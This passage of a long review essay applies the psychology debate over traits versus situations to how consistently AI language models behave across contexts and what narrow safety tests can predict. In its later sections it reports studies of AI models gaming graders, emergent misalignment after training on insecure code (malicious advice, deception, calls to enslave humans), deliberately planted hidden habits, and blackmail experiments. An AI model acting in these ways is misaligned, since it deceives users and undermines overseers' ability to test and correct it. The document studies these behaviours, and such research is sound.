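| Closeness of the person giving orders | Obeying orders to give electric shocks | .36 |

(A minus sign means people did less of something as the experimenters increased the first factor.) Typical effects are smaller than these famous ones. According to a large review that W. W. Norton cites, the average situational effect in social psychology corresponds to a correlation of .21, and about two-thirds of effects fall between .06 and .36.

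An experimental effect that most people would call powerful can have a correlation of only .40. Suppose that researchers put half their subjects in a hurry, and that 30 percent of these stop to help, compared with 70 percent of the others. The correlation is exactly .40. Funder's chapter uses the same arithmetic to defend traits. With a correlation of .40, a forecast of who will do well in a job would be right 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. This is a little generous, because it assumes that the trait and the outcome are each divided into two equal categories. If both follow bell curves instead, the formula used earlier for the marshmallow forecasts gives 63 percent.

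The effect sizes on both sides of the comparison depend on study design. An experimenter can make a situational effect larger by choosing more extreme conditions, and a trait researcher can get a higher correlation by studying a more varied group of people. No experiment samples situations as they occur in life, so the table can't establish that persons and situations matter equally in general. It does show that situationists can't dismiss correlations of .30 to .40 as too small to matter without also dismissing their own classic findings.

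Funder also objects that situationists looked for the wrong kind of consistency. Almost everyone talks more at a party than in a line at a government office, but whoever talks most at the party is likely to talk most in the line too. Trait psychologists claim only that people rank in roughly the same order, even as everyone's behavior changes. This consistency seems to depend on the behavior. Funder expects more of it in how loudly people speak or how much they gesture than in goal-directed behavior, such as trying to impress someone.

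Funder's defense of everyday judgment is less convincing. English has 17,953 words for traits, by one count, and he argues that people coin such words because they describe something important. But people would coin the same words if they systematically overestimated one another's consistency.

### Traits and the course of a life

Situationists mostly asked whether traits could predict single acts. Trait psychologists replied that traits predict averages over many acts better, as Seymour Epstein argued in 1979, and that they also predict how people's lives turn out. In *The Power of Personality* (2007), Roberts, Kuncel and colleagues reviewed studies that measured people's traits and then followed those people for years. They compared traits with two well-established predictors, intelligence and socioeconomic status (a combination of factors such as income, education and occupation). For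 deaths, they reported both the correlation and the relative risk, which is how many times as likely one group was to die as another.

| Predictor of earlier death | Average relative risk | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Low socioeconomic status | 1.24 | .02 |
| Low intelligence | 1.19 | .06 |
| Neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel bad) | 1.15 | .05 |
| Hostility | 1.14 | .04 |
| Low extraversion or positive emotion | 1.04 | .07 |
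| Low conscientiousness | too few studies | .09 |

Roberts and colleagues conclude from the correlations that these traits predict death better than socioeconomic status does, although status is the stronger predictor by relative risk. They preferred correlations because researchers had divided people into groups in many different ways, which makes relative risks hard to compare. But a correlation depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose the poorer half of a population is 1.24 times as likely to die during a study as the richer half. The correlation is .01 if 1 percent of the whole population dies and .11 if half does. Several of the personality studies followed people with cancer, heart disease or kidney disease, while many studies of status followed large general populations, so some of the traits' apparent advantage may come from who was in the studies.

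The results for divorce are stronger. Neuroticism correlated with later divorce at .17, agreeableness at −.18 and conscientiousness at −.13, compared with −.05 for socioeconomic status. These studies controlled for fewer background factors than the mortality studies did. Like critics of the marshmallow replication, Roberts and colleagues warn that controls can hide part of a real effect. For success at work, they found that traits predicted about as well as status and intelligence did.

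These correlations could have been inflated in the way the early marshmallow results were, so it matters whether they hold up in new samples. In *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?*, Soto (2019) repeated tests of 78 published links between life outcomes and the Big Five, the standard set of broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Soto registered the plans in advance, and the typical sample had about 1,500 people. Of the attempts, 87 percent found a significant link in the expected direction, and the links were typically 77 percent as strong as in the original studies. That is a good record for psychology, given that effects shrank by half on average in the large replication project mentioned earlier, the Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological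 Science*.

However, Soto measured both traits and outcomes with questionnaires that online panel members filled in at a single time. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Replicability Project Bolsters Research Correlating Personality Traits and Life Outcomes* notes that effects in the replications tended to be larger where the original study had also used self-reported outcomes. People who like to describe themselves favorably may report both better traits and better lives. Soto (2021) also distinguishes a replicable link, which reappears when someone closely repeats the study, from a generalizable one, which also appears with different kinds of people, measures and analyses.

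*Who Does Well in Life?* (2012) shows how much the choice of outcome matters. Each of the Big Five correlated with income and wealth at no more than .20 in either direction, while intelligence correlated with income at .34 and with wealth at .40. The traits predicted life satisfaction better than intelligence did, with correlations of .17 to .36. The strongest correlation between a trait and an outcome, −.75, was between emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) and negative feelings. This is hardly a prediction, since people who say they are calm and don't worry have more or less said that they seldom feel bad. In *Intelligence, Personality, and the Prediction of Life Outcomes*, Stankov (2023) considers the case for predicting life outcomes from the Big Five poorly supported and wants researchers to explore other ways of assessing personality.

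Traits predict life outcomes, but modestly, and like marshmallow waiting times they reveal little about any one person. These findings also don't support narrow tests, because most of the studies used broad questionnaires about how people usually behave, which differ a great deal from a single act in a laboratory.

### Strong and weak situations

Mischel later focused more on when individual differences matter. Cautious and daring drivers both stop at a red light, but daring drivers are more likely to drive through a yellow one. Psychologists call the red light a strong situation because everyone understands it the same way, knows what to do, has a good reason to do it and is able to. In a weak situation, like the yellow light, the cues are ambiguous or conflicting, so people's dispositions can affect their behavior more.

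An early report in Time magazine described Mark May's study of 245 children at a public school in Manhattan. It said that 3 percent of the children cheated on examinations when teachers watched closely, and that more cheated when teachers left the room or stopped paying attention.

A strong situation also puts a limit on correlations. Suppose that 30 percent of the children cheat when nobody is watching, and that these include every one of the 3 percent who cheat under a teacher's eye. The children are then as consistent as those two rates allow. Yet the correlation between cheating when watched and cheating when unwatched is

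(.03 − .03 × .30) / √(.03 × .97 × .30 × .70) = .27

which is below Mischel's ceiling. Nearly all the children who would cheat if they could get away with it behave well under supervision, so the supervised test can't distinguish them from the honest ones. A safety test that almost every AI model passes has the same problem. It may correctly show that models behave well under those conditions, but it gives little information about which of them would behave worst with fewer cues about what to do.

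The evidence that strong situations reduce the influence of personality is mixed. A 2009 study by Rustin Meyer, Reeshad Dalal and Silvia Bonaccio found that conscientiousness predicted job performance better in occupations where workers had more freedom, but a 2017 study found that the strength of the situation did not change how closely narcissism was related to self-promotion. William Cooper and Michael Withey complained in 2009 that psychologists had come to treat the idea as established without testing it enough. The reasoning is also circular if researchers call a situation strong only after seeing everyone in it behave alike, so they have to rate its strength beforehand, for example by how clear the rules are and how serious the consequences of breaking them would be.

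### If–then profiles

Mischel's most constructive reply to the trait psychologists was a 1995 paper with Yuichi Shoda, who had also led the 1990 marshmallow follow-up. They argued that the variation that trait researchers averaged away could itself be a stable part of personality. One child might be aggressive if other children tease her but not if adults punish her, while another might do the opposite. Mischel and Shoda called such a pattern an if–then profile.

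Their evidence came from a summer camp for children with behavior problems, where observers recorded what 84 children did over six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. They noted how each child responded to five kinds of event: teasing or provocation by a peer, a friendly approach by a peer, and praise, a warning, or punishment from an adult. Nearly all children are more aggressive when teased than when praised, so the researchers compared each child with the camp average for the same kind of event. They then split the observations into two sets and checked whether each child's profile across the five events was similar in both. For verbal aggression, the average correlation between the two profiles was .47, so the profiles were partly stable. With only five kinds of event, though, an individual child's correlation could easily be high or low by chance.

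The table uses invented figures to show what an average can hide. Each child meets each kind of event 20 times, and each figure is the number of aggressive responses.

| Event | Camp average | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| A peer teases | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| A peer is friendly | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| An adult praises | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An adult warns | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| An adult punishes | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Total out of 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

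Anna and Ben are each as aggressive overall as the average child at the camp, so a trait score based on these totals would be the same for both. Compared with the camp average, Anna's profile is +4, +2, 0, −2, −4 and Ben's is −4, −2, 0, +2, +4. An adult about to punish one of them would expect an aggressive response 20 percent of the time based on the totals, but 5 percent of the time for Anna and 45 percent for Ben based on the profiles.

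If half the children at a camp were like Anna and half like Ben, aggression when teased would correlate at −1 with aggression when punished. The children's behavior would still be quite predictable to anyone who knew their profiles, but someone who saw only the correlation might conclude that they had no stable disposition to be aggressive. Each person's behavior can therefore be very orderly even when cross-situational consistency is low.

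The totals also match only because the five events are equally common. Suppose both children move to a school where 60 percent of these events are teasing and the other four make up 10 percent each. Ben would still respond aggressively 20 percent of the time, but Anna's rate would double to 40 percent. To predict behavior in a new place, we need both the profile and the mix of situations there, which is why Voudouris and colleagues want tests of AI models to report how behavior changes with the situation.

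To explain the profiles, Mischel and Shoda proposed that each person has a stable network of interpretations, expectations, feelings, goals and skills, and that different situations activate different parts of it. Ben might see punishment as unfair but teasing as a joke. Researchers can use this theory to decide where to look, but not to predict which features of a situation matter to a particular child. The camp staff had weeks of observation to find out. Estimating a profile also takes far more data than estimating an average, because each part of the profile depends on only some of the observations.

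### A trait as a spread of moments

In 2001 William Fleeson proposed a way to reconcile stable traits with variable behavior. Participants in his studies reported several times a day, for about two weeks, how talkative, hardworking, and so on they had just been. Fleeson called behavior at each moment a state, and described a trait as a person's whole distribution of states. Most people's states varied widely, so someone who was quiet on average still had very talkative moments. But the average and shape of a person's distribution were much more stable than any single state.

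If two people's talkativeness is measured on a scale from 1 to 7, one might average 4.5 and the other 3.5, each with a standard deviation of 1.2 from moment to moment. If we treat the distributions as bell curves and pick a random moment from each person's life, the difference between the two moments has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.2 × √2, or about 1.7. The person who is more talkative on average will then be the more talkative one 72 percent of the time, so a single comparison will rank the two people wrongly 28 percent of the time.

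Fleeson's account explains why a stable trait can be a poor predictor of a single act, but by itself it doesn't explain why someone is talkative at one moment and silent at another. If–then profiles are meant to explain these changes. The two ideas are compatible because Anna's aggression also has a distribution, and her profile describes which events produce its high and low values.

### The philosophers' version

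Some philosophers used the same experiments to attack virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that explains good conduct by traits such as honesty and courage. Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that there may be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense. John Doris made a more moderate case in *Lack of Character* (2002). He accepted that people have stable dispositions but thought most of them are narrow. For example, a person might be reliably honest in exams but not about money.

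Situationists often cite a 1972 experiment by Alice Isen and Paula Levin as evidence that compassion has little influence on whether people help others. Some people using a public telephone found a dime that the researchers had left in the coin return. A woman then dropped her papers nearby. Of the 16 people who had found a dime, 14 helped her, compared with one of the 25 who had not. These figures correspond to a correlation of .85, four times the average situational effect, which should have made readers suspicious. A replication published in 1974 found no effect of the dime.

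Virtue ethicists have better replies than pointing to one failed replication. They note that Aristotle thought full virtue was rare, so finding that most people are inconsistent doesn't refute him. But a trait that hardly anyone has can't help us predict what ordinary people will do. Gopal Sreenivasan raised a different objection in 2002. Hartshorne and May decided which acts counted as dishonest, but a child who pockets a stray coin may not think that keeping found money is dishonest. That child could consistently avoid whatever the child regards as dishonest and still look inconsistent on the tests. This is a fair objection to concluding that the child has no honest character, but it is less helpful for predicting whether the child will take the coin.

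### What each side now accepts

Few psychologists now defend either side's strongest claims. Mischel protested that people had misread his 1968 book as denying that personality exists, and his later theory depends on stable differences between people. Trait psychologists accept that behavior changes greatly with circumstances and that one act is a poor predictor of a different kind of act. Roberts and colleagues write that explaining behavior requires both the person and the situation. In a review of the field, McAdams and Olson (2010) call personality a robust predictor of behavior, especially of behavior averaged across situations and over time.

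Fleeson and Erik Noftle have argued that the debate ended in a synthesis, because the two sides had often been measuring different kinds of consistency. A person's single acts in different situations correlate weakly, but their average behavior is stable over time, and the same act in the same situation can be highly repeatable. Hartshorne and May had already found two of these patterns. Whether a child copied was a good predictor of whether the child would copy again six months later, but a poor predictor of whether the child would cheat in other ways. Researchers still disagree about whether a few broad traits best summarize a person, or whether useful predictions need a profile of how that person responds to particular situations.

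## How far AI models behave alike from one context to another

Researchers have begun to measure how consistently language models behave across situations by giving each model the same task in several contexts. In the studies so far, a model's broad tendencies often stay the same from one context to another, but the details of its behavior can change considerably.

### Nine models writing in five contexts

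In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had nine models write about 100 topics, from history to sports, in five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script, and a plain text with no setting specified. Each model wrote five texts per topic in each context, for a total of 2,500 texts per model. Automatic classifiers scored each text on 11 traits: six emotions, such as joy and fear, and the Big Five personality traits. For each trait, the researchers ranked the models in each context and measured how well the five rankings agreed.

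They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order in every context and 0 if the rankings cancel out. The figures in the following example are invented, and each is the number of flattering remarks per 100 texts.

| Model | News article | School essay | Vlog script | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
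| Average | 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 |

From least to most flattering, the order is A, B, C in news articles and school essays, but B, A, C in vlogs. Adding up each model's three ranks gives 4 for A, 5 for B and 9 for C. If the contexts had agreed completely, the sums would have been 3, 6 and 9. W compares how far the two sets of sums spread around their average of 6:

W = ((4 − 6)² + (5 − 6)² + (9 − 6)²) / ((3 − 6)² + (6 − 6)² + (9 − 6)²) = 14/18 = .78

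In the same table, Model A is 2 below the overall average of 10 flattering remarks, and vlogs are 2 above it. If these effects simply added up, A's vlogs would contain 10, but they contain 12. The extra 2 are what statisticians call an interaction, an effect of this particular combination of model and context. Squaring the effects and adding them up over all nine cells gives 24 for the models, 24 for the contexts and 12 for the interactions. So 40 percent of the variance is due to the model, 40 percent to the context and 20 percent to the interaction.

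Averaged over the 11 traits, Trhlik and colleagues found exactly this split of 40, 40 and 20 percent. A context that makes every model more cheerful by the same amount doesn't change their order, so a ranking from one context can be wrong in another only because of the interaction between model and context.

Their average W was .66. Five random rankings would have a W of .2 on average, so .66 reflects less agreement than it seems to. A more familiar figure is the average rank correlation between two contexts, which is (mW − 1)/(m − 1) for m contexts, or about .58 here. Across traits, W ranged from .90 for surprise to .36 for fear, whose average correlation was only .20. The rankings from vlogs differed most from those in the other contexts, correlating with them at .36 on average.

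A correlation of .58 can't be compared directly with the .23 that Hartshorne and May found between different tests of children's honesty, because each model's score in a context was an average over 500 texts, while a child's score usually came from a single test. The models also wrote very similar texts. The median difference between a model's score and that of a reference text was 0.3 percentage points, and on conscientiousness all nine models in all five contexts fell within a range of 0.2 points. Models that close together can change places in a ranking without any user noticing. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that rankings of this kind are noisier than they look, but don't claim that the models behaved very differently from one context to another.

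### Preferences that change with the task

The same researchers' main experiments found larger effects. They asked five models to choose between two countries, for instance by which has better vibes or a higher life expectancy, and between two outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving $1 million. The models made each choice while writing in one of the five contexts. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had earlier found that models' choices between outcomes were coherent and held up when the wording or language changed, and treated them as the models' own values.

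For the countries, the researchers made 300 comparisons, covering every pair of contexts on each of six questions for each of five models. The context had a statistically significant effect on the model's choices in 37 percent of them. The researchers also tested smaller changes on one of the models. Rewording the prompts had a significant effect in 10 percent of comparisons, and changing how randomly the model picked its words had one in 5 percent, which is what chance would produce. A tester who checks only whether a result survives rewording can therefore miss most of the variation that real tasks would bring.

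The overall ranking of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of .96 between any two. But the list ran from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and any two sensible rankings of such a list will agree closely. Outcomes of the same kind changed order more, and 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in vlogs and for none in the other three contexts.

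The researchers also calculated exchange rates, or how much a model values one outcome relative to another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Comparing the extremes makes the instability look large. The typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55, which would still be a serious error in an estimate of how much a model values a human life.

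Most tests of values ask the plain question with no task around it. On questions of taste about countries, all five models leaned further toward rich Western countries under the plain question than they did on average across contexts, and further toward poorer countries in vlogs, so answers to the plain question are a biased basis for predicting what a model will write in a vlog.

One objection is that a model writing a Reddit post may just be imitating a Reddit user, while its own preferences stay the same. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish this from a change in the model's preferences. The distinction matters less for predicting the model's output than for learning what it values, since readers will see the post either way.

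### Personas, life events and bad smells

Companies that build products on a language model usually give it standing instructions about how to behave, and these can have a much larger effect than the format of a text. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) combined five models with five personas: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. All 25 combinations answered questions from an internet forum and then judged one another's anonymized answers against a written list of values. Judges whose own answers scored well counted for more. The persona accounted for 79 percent of the variance in the final scores and the model for 21 percent.

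Chang and colleagues take the 21 percent as evidence that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. That seems right, but both percentages depend on which personas and models the researchers chose. If the personas' effects had been half as large, their variance would have been a quarter as large, and with the same five models their share would have fallen from 79 to about 48 percent. The split also has no separate share for the interaction between model and persona, so it doesn't show whether the most considerate model under one persona was also the most considerate under another, which a customer needs to know to choose a model before adding a persona.

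In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave four models a standard personality questionnaire, then gave it again after telling them that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or an office, or had just gone through one of six life events, such as a marriage or the loss of a job. The scores were nearly the same each time when the questionnaire was repeated without such a story. After an imagined divorce, however, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion score fell by 10 points and its neuroticism score rose by 12, on a scale with a maximum of 60.

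The prompts told the models to take the circumstances into account, so some of the change in their answers comes from following instructions. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. The text says Claude Sonnet 4 lost more than 12 points on two traits after bad news, but a table of average effects puts the same model close to the human level. The results also come from a questionnaire, and a model's answers may not match what it does.

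Yu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini in two agent frameworks, programs that let a model plan and act in several steps. In the imagined places, conscientiousness typically fell by about 2 points for the model alone, by 4 to 6 points in one framework, and by nearly 20 in the other. Testing only the model would therefore have been a poor way to predict how either framework behaved.

Irrelevant context can also change how a model answers a question. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* put short stories or pictures before questions from three moral benchmarks. The stories were pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). On questions with an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that a small Llama model would choose the moral action by an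 average of 30 percentage points.

Unpleasant stories lowered this probability by no more than 9 points compared with neutral stories in any of the models, so at least two-thirds of the Llama model's drop came from having an irrelevant story before the question, whatever its mood. The mood mattered more in another benchmark, where the model judged other people's behavior. Unpleasant stories made a small Gemma model more likely to call an action wrong, by 48 points compared with no story and 53 compared with a neutral one. On longer, more complicated dilemmas, the stories still changed the answers, but not in a consistent direction. Three of the four models in the text experiments had only 3 to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than leading models have, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over.

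### The same behavior for different reasons

A behavior can be equally common in two contexts but have different causes. In some runs of the marshmallow game that Bogdanov and colleagues gave to eight models, the model could see what other players were choosing. This made almost no difference to how often models took the early reward, but it changed the reasons they wrote down just before taking it. When models could see other players, they cited them as a reason 5 percent of the time. They mentioned being tired of waiting 8 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when they played alone.

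The reasons models gave for quitting also changed during the game and varied across models. Models that quit in the first six steps cited craving 43 percent of the time. Those that quit in the last six cited it 16 percent of the time and more often weighed costs against benefits. Claude 3 Haiku cited costs and benefits for 72 percent of its early exits, while GPT-OSS-20B cited craving for 59 percent of its own.

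Bogdanov and colleagues don't assume that these written reasons caused the choices. But if the reasons are even partly accurate, two models with the same score could react differently to a change in the game. A larger second reward might change the choices of the model that weighs costs and benefits but have little effect on the other model's. The test score would then predict their behavior only in games much like the original.

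Good behavior can vary with context. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, argue that a warm agent should treat a grieving user differently from one who is planning a trip, and that testers should look for a stable if–then pattern. They built 17 characters on the same model. When asked about a coworker who takes credit for the user's work, a skeptical character and an earnest one both advised a calm, direct talk, in nearly the same words. Only the skeptical one added that the user should gather evidence before going to a manager. It also added a similar precaution to its advice about a friend's weak novel. Two prompts are too few to establish a pattern, but a single average score would miss this kind of consistency.

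### One internal cause in many situations

The studies so far compare outputs. If a model has anything like a broad trait, researchers should also be able to find something inside it that affects its behavior in many situations. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for this in an 8-billion-parameter model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of separate features, each active only some of the time.

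For each of the Big Five traits, the researchers wrote 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation and looked for features in the model that were active in one reaction but not the other. Their feature for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of the 500 careless ones. After they rewrote the reactions in different words, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature was not just responding to particular words. They then turned the features up or down while the model gave advice in separate situations. Its choices moved toward or away from the corresponding trait as expected, and its results on tests of social skill also changed.

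This is good evidence that one internal cause can affect behavior in many situations. But Zhang and colleagues changed the feature artificially, perhaps much more than it would change by itself. To support a prediction from a narrow test, the feature would also have to explain why one model ordinarily behaves differently from another, which the experiment doesn't show. Other evidence suggests that traits are less unified inside a model than this experiment implies. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) examined two other models of the same size and found that the neurons involved in one trait could differ between topics about as much as the neurons for different traits did.

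### When training on one fault spreads

The strongest case for narrow tests comes from an unexpected training result. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model, using only examples of code, to write programs with security holes and not warn the user about them. In about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave malicious advice, deceived people or said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

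In a comparison from the same work, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to teach a computer security class. The model learned to write the same kind of code but did not become broadly misaligned. This suggests that the code itself did not cause the broad misalignment, and that the spread to other behavior depended on what writing the code implied about its author.

Later experiments found that other kinds of narrow training also change behavior they didn't target. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, cite a study in which training a model to be warmer also made it more likely to tell users what they want to hear. They describe a possible explanation, which is that a model learns from its original training text how different kinds of character behave. Training it in one behavior may then make it more likely to act like a character who behaves that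 way, including that character's other habits.

Training a model to behave well in some situations can also improve its behavior in others. According to Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, OpenAI trained a model on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, and its behavior improved on several other tests. Samyani and Jozdien repeated this with public data and got the same result on GPT-OSS-20B, but much weaker results on other models. They suspect their data was not good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, some training reduced misbehavior in very different situations, while other training reduced it mostly in the test itself. So training on a narrow behavior sometimes changes a broad disposition, but not yet reliably.

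Although one fault can lead to many others, finding that fault in a test doesn't necessarily mean the model has the rest. The experiments started with a cause and observed its effects, whereas a tester sees one effect and has to guess the cause.

### Behavioral couplings

Hahm and colleagues created such links on purpose, which lets us see what a test could and could not have detected. They call two behaviors coupled if training a model to show one makes it show the other. They invented three characters, each with two unrelated traits. Ducky explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Quanquer is fascinated by quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees.

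The researchers first trained the model on 1,000 invented documents about a character, such as encyclopedia articles and stories, mixed with ordinary web pages. They then trained it on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the character's two habits. For Ducky, these were explanations of science in the style of a rubber duck. The researchers measured how often the other habit appeared in 100 answers to questions designed to bring it out. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B, one of their two models, across the three characters.

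| Training | Answers showing the other habit |
|---|---|
| Documents only | 0% |
| One habit only | 0% |
| Documents, then a similar habit that the character doesn't have | 0–10% |
| Documents, then one of the character's habits | 49–93% |

With the second model included, the last row ranges from 23 to 93 percent. The third row shows that not just any further training would have brought out the other habit. For example, after the Quanquer documents, training the model to be interested in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics produced talk of conquest in only 10 percent of answers.

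Couplings could also form a chain. The researchers added documents about a second character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. No document mentioned both rubber ducks and whisky, so a search of the training data for one linking the two behaviors would find nothing. Yet after training on the rubber-duck style, the model recommended whisky in 64 percent of relevant answers. The figures for the other two characters were 71 and 100 percent.

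These couplings are artificial. Each set of documents repeated the same two habits a thousand times, which ordinary training data rarely does. The percentages therefore don't indicate how common strong couplings are in models that people use.

### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

Traits can also spread when nobody has written documents about them. Reinforcement learning makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely, and any other feature that those answers happen to share becomes more common too. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that the geneticist George Price devised for evolution. In its simplest form, it is

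change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z)

Here z is the amount of the trait in an answer, and w, which averages 1, is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability. Cov is the covariance of w and z, the average of w × z minus the product of their averages. It is positive when training tends to favor answers with more of the trait.

Suppose that half of a model's answers to math problems are right, and that 60 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones compliment the user. Half of all answers then contain a compliment. If a round of training doubles the probability of each right answer relative to each wrong one, w is 4/3 for right answers and 2/3 for wrong ones. The average of w × z is ½ × 4/3 × .6 + ½ × 2/3 × .4, or .533. Compliments have therefore risen by 3.3 percentage points from the old average of .5, although they did not affect the grades. If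 training continued until every answer was right, and nothing else changed, 60 percent of answers would contain a compliment. Soubki and colleagues found that their equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models during real training.

Whether training makes compliments more or less common depends on the tasks. If wrong answers had contained more compliments, the same training would have made compliments rarer. Two traits that rise together in one company's training may be unrelated in another's.

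Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organizations, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments. A trick for passing one kind of programming test is useless in a medical quiz, but working out what the grader rewards can help in both. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a simplified mathematical model, in which reward-seeking prevails if training is varied enough, even when it starts out very rare. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* adds that training can strengthen a habit that the reward neither favors nor discourages, so a model's habits before training also matter.

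If varied training does favor general strategies, future models might have broader dispositions than current ones, and we might learn more about them from a narrow test. The evidence from real models is mixed. OpenAI's o3 became more responsive to its grader's supposed preferences during training. Apollo Research also reports that a model trained to exploit flaws in its grading shifted toward the grader's preferences by 86 percent on average, compared with 33 percent for the unmodified model. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the o3 experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the increase.

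Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusion about o3 to programming tasks. They point out that a model might be most sensitive to reward in the kind of task it was trained on, such as programming or conversations rated by people. Even a general strategy such as pleasing the grader could then appear in one context and not in another.

### From a shared cause to a test score

Training experiments show that two behaviors can have a common cause. Whether a score on one predicts the other depends on how often that cause produces the score. For example, a model may write insecure code because it had the kind of training that leads to emergent misalignment, or because it isn't good at programming.

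Suppose there are 1,000 models. Ten were trained on insecure code in a way that tends to affect their other behavior, and eight of these are broadly misaligned. Another 200 write insecure code only because they are weak programmers, and two of them are misaligned for some other reason. The remaining 790 write sound code, and eight of those are misaligned. A test for insecure code flags 210 models, of which ten, or about 5 percent, are misaligned, compared with about 1 percent of the models that pass. The test has some value, but most of the models it flags are not misaligned, and it misses eight of the 18 that are.

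If the 200 weak programmers learned to write sound code, the test would pick out only ten models, eight of them misaligned. Emergent misalignment would be exactly as strong as before. The test would be far more informative only because lack of skill, the main competing explanation for faulty code, had been removed. A tester therefore needs to check a model's capability before treating a narrow fault as a sign of a broad one.

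In experiments by Hahm and colleagues, two models behaved alike in one context and differently in another, for reasons unrelated to capability. The researchers trained one model only on the rubber-duck style, and trained the other on text about Ducky first. Both ended up explaining science like a duck, but only the second told users to let their friendships fade. A test of the duck style could not have distinguished the two models, however many questions it included.

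Testing directly for the harmful behavior would have worked at that point, but not earlier. When the model had been trained only on the documents, none of its answers discouraged friendships, the same result as for a model that had never been trained on anything about Ducky. A company could test such a model, find nothing wrong, and sell it to a customer who then brings out the behavior by training it on something harmless.

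Testers have one inexpensive way to look for couplings in advance. When Hahm and colleagues instructed the models that had read the documents to show one habit, the other appeared in 45 to 56 percent of answers, with no further training. The same instructions had no such effect on models that had not read the documents. A tester could therefore ask a model to adopt many different styles and interests, and check its conduct under each. But in the training experiment, habits that were only similar to the first one brought out very little of the second, so the tester would have to try nearly the right one.

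## Personality questionnaires and self-descriptions as predictors

Testing a model in many contexts and styles is slow, and asking it to describe itself would be much faster. Psychologists have many self-description questionnaires, which supply most of the evidence that human traits predict life outcomes, so researchers have tried them on language models too.

### How a language model takes a personality test

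A personality questionnaire asks people to rate how well short statements, such as "I am the life of the party," describe them. The ratings for all the statements about one trait combine into a score. A person can rate that example by remembering parties, but a language model normally has no memory of its past conversations, so its rating depends on its training and the prompt. Researchers have to test whether that rating predicts anything about the model's other behavior.

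In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 statements and one with 44. (The journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, came out in 2025.) They presented each statement separately so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and took the rating the model gave the highest probability as its answer. To vary the answers, they told the model to respond as the person in one of 50 short self-descriptions, such as someone who works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli. They also worded the instructions and the rating scale in five ways each, which gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

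Models not yet trained to follow instructions answered inconsistently, and their scores on the two questionnaires correlated at about zero. Among models with that training, the correlation ranged from .28 to .90 and was generally higher for larger models. The researchers could also shift the scores by adding phrases such as "extremely talkative" to the prompt.

Other studies found less stable scores. *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models' scores changed more than people's when the questionnaire was repeated or reworded. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) warns that the order of the statements and the earlier conversation can also change the scores. These findings are compatible with the high correlations, because Serapio-García and colleagues presented every statement alone, which removed the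 influence of order and earlier conversation.

### Instructions that change both the score and the behavior

Serapio-García and colleagues also looked for a link between questionnaire scores and behavior. They had four models write social media posts under 2,250 prompts that described a personality, and used software to rate the personality the posts expressed. These ratings correlated with the models' questionnaire scores under the same prompts at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García describes the method as a way to test how well an AI evaluation predicts behavior in the real world.

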